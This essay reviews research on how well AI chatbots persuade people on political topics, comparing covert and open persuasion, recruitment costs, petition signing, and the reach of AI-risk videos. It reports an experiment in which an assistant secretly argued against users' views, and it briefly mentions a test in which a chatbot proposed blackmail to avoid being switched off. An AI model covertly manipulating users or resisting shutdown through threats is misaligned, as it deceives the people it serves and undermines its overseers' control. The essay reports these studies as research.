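*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

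In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI, a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, people in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

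Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the gap is that UBI seldom came up. The team had picked the topic because it relates to jobs, money and the effects of AI, and had paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention UBI. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the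 group's conversations.

But rarity only roughly halved the effect, and something else cut it by a further factor of five. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times what the team found.

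The most likely cause is that a passing mention is a weak argument. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up UBI encountered its argument more than twice as often as users who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

Secrecy does not seem to make persuasion weaker. In the first four weeks, the team had paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly presented a favourable view of it to some participants and a balanced view to the rest. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, because everyone was discussing the subject.

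Timing also favours the open conversation, because the team measured its effect immediately but measured the effect of the covert mentions in the final survey, when some were weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opening to make its case in the day before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is rough because what people chose to talk about determined who was in the group, but it fits the follow-up studies, in which effects faded quickly at first.

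Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each of these changes was a little over 0.1 standard deviations, about three times the secret instructions' effect on users' opinion of UBI.

The experiment suggests that briefly mentioning AI risk in conversations about other topics would do little to make people take it seriously. They would have to agree to a conversation about it.

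### How few people accept the invitation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many people would talk with a chatbot about politics. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. A second advertisement offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote something to the chatbot and 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages.

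Political campaigns that send text messages get similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but that doesn't show whether the texts helped.

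Marty Santalucia, whose company sells AI texting to campaigns, gave similar figures in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reporting 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. Santalucia also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those responders exchange ten or more texts. The 1% figure is compatible with the higher response rate if most replies don't lead to a conversation. Santalucia has an obvious reason to count generously, since the company sells the service.

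The main obstacle seems to be getting people to start the conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people continued well past the two turns required for payment. They had already signed up for a paid study, though, and Chen and colleagues found that people from a paid survey panel were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through the advertisements.

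People are more willing to talk when they start the conversation themselves. Recent surveys found that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Politics is still a small part of what people ask chatbots about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues.

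Ordinary chatbots could be an important channel for arguments about AI risk, because someone who asks an assistant whether AI could kill everyone has already chosen the subject and is likely to read the answer. But the company that built the assistant controls how it replies and has its own interest in what the public believes about AI.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used their recruitment figures to compare the price of persuading voters by chatbot and by video. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked with a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. In a second experiment on three issues, a newer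 chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people still persuaded after a month. A conversation with someone recruited through a Meta advertisement that offered no payment cost $3.68, so with 5% still persuaded, each persuaded voter cost $74. Paying people $1 lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website lowered it to $48.

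Chen and colleagues assumed that showing the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement would cost 5 cents per view. Viewers waiting for another video are less attentive than paid participants, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain. The median answer was 14%. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, which gives a cost of $100 per voter.

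They made no such reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge this, but it decides the result, as the same calculation with equal reductions shows.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

The published comparison takes the video's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. A chatbot probably loses less of its effect outside an experiment than a video does, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention. But even if the chatbot lost none of its effect and the video lost as much as the median expert expected, the video would cost $7 per voter and the chatbot at least $48. The model's side of a conversation cost about 5 cents, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent on finding someone to talk to.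 The published figures are therefore better evidence that generating the words is cheap than that persuasion is, though Simon cites them as a sign that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory.

The chatbot is also hard to scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults, about half the total, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

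### Petitions and donations

A campaign may need signatures or money more than changed minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted as signing, participants had to go to a separate website after the conversation, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

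Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, they raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first study also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus payment.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few points, neither figure rules out a moderate correlation. (The 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.)

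Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, as in earlier experiments, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but produced signatures mostly among people who already supported it. Opponents can become less opposed without wanting to sign, and supporters may only need to be asked.

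Most Americans already say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, so a campaign for AI safety rules could find many potential signatories for its petition without changing anyone's mind. A better essay on the alignment problem might therefore add few signatures. A large number of signatures is also poor evidence that the campaign changed anyone's beliefs.

Signing takes a minute and costs nothing, so donations are a slightly harder test, and AI did well there too. In the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour to raise money for Save the Children by text chat. Across 1,020 conversations, the canvassers were less than a third as effective as the AI.

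The sums behind that ratio were less impressive, since participants were dividing only £1. The people the canvassers wrote to had also agreed in advance to a conversation. Neither study tested whether people would change careers or call a legislator, which are much more demanding actions that AI risk campaigners often want.

### The reach of AI risk videos and books

Groups that warn about AI have started paying popular video makers to reach their audiences. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Each got roughly 200 times as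 many views as ControlAI's whole channel, and no choice of argument or format in the experiments so far has multiplied a message's persuasiveness by that much.

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump oppose these groups, calling them "doomers" and accusing them of holding back American progress.

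When an advocacy group sponsors a video to reach a presenter's audience, the presenter may not agree with the group's message. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who trust Green may take the sponsored warning more seriously from him than they would from ControlAI, but they may also hear his own opinion at other times.

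Competition for attention also affects what the videos say. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to stay switched on. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. There was no comparison group, so other things may have helped, but changing that one word may have affected the video's total influence more than anything in its script. A title can also attract viewers by misleading them about what the researchers found.

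Unsponsored news can draw more views than all of this. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew about 60 times as many views as the SciShow episode, although a view of a post may only mean that someone scrolled past it.

The reach of longer works is harder to measure. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but that figure doesn't show how many people watched the film. Sales of a book such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would overstate its readership, since many buyers never finish a book. They would also leave out people who encountered its argument elsewhere, such as in Green's interview with one of its two authors.

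None of these figures measures whether anyone's beliefs changed. A maker who wants funding has good reason to report view counts, which are easy to collect and often large.

### Multiplying the numbers

A rough calculation can combine reach with the experimental results:

people still persuaded after a month = people reached × share who engage × immediate effect × persistence

The example below compares an essay, a sponsored video and an AI dialogue that people are invited to by text message. An effect of 13 points means that 13 more people in every hundred support the position.

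| | Essay | Video | AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 open it (assumed) | 1.8 million views (measured) | 1.1 million invitations (measured) |
| Share who engage | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 0.9% (measured) |
| Immediate effect | 9 points (assumed) | 13 points (measured) | 13 points (measured) |
| Persistence after about a month | 50% (measured) | 38% (measured) | 38% (measured) |
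| People still persuaded | 1,350 | 27,000 | 490 |

The reach figures come from the SciShow episode and the Wisconsin text campaign. Engaging means reading most of an essay, watching most of a video, or replying in the text dialogue. The share who engage is much higher among people who open an essay or click on a video than among those who receive an unexpected text, because the first group is already somewhat interested.

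The estimated effects of the video and the dialogue come from the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their persistence is also based on that experiment, where 5 of the original 13 points remained. That share is close to the one third that *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports for dialogues about election candidates. The essay's estimated effect of 9 points is two thirds of the dialogue's, because a 200-word message achieved that proportion in the British political experiments. This estimate may be too low, since Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that articles did about as well as chatbots at changing belief in false election rumours. The estimate of the essay's persistence comes from the newspaper op-eds.

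For each of the three formats, between 4 and 5 of every hundred people who engage are persuaded a month later. The video persuades the most people in total because 540,000 people engage with it, compared with 30,000 for the essay and about 10,000 for the dialogue.

The video would still lead if only 14% of its experimental effect held up outside the experiment, leaving about 3,700 people persuaded. At 1%, the most pessimistic expert's figure, it would leave about 270 persuaded and come last. That figure seems too low, because people who choose a video probably pay more attention than people who sit through an advertisement.

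The dialogue would match the essay only if 2.5% of those invited replied, nearly three times the share in Wisconsin. A campaign using the paid Meta advertisement would have to show it to about 61 million people, at a cost of about $2 million, to have as many conversations as the video has attentive viewers.

All the measured effects come from paid participants and from topics other than AI risk. If people are harder to persuade about AI risk, every total would shrink, but the order would change only if one format lost much more of its effect than the others. The dialogue may have an extra advantage with newcomers, but it would need to be almost three times as effective as in the example to match the essay.

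The dialogue looks better if the goal is to collect signatures. If the people who replied in Wisconsin had been as responsive as the participants in the petition experiments, 10,000 conversations would have produced roughly 1,300 to 2,000 extra signatures. These would have stayed on the petition, whereas the number of persuaded supporters in the table falls every month.
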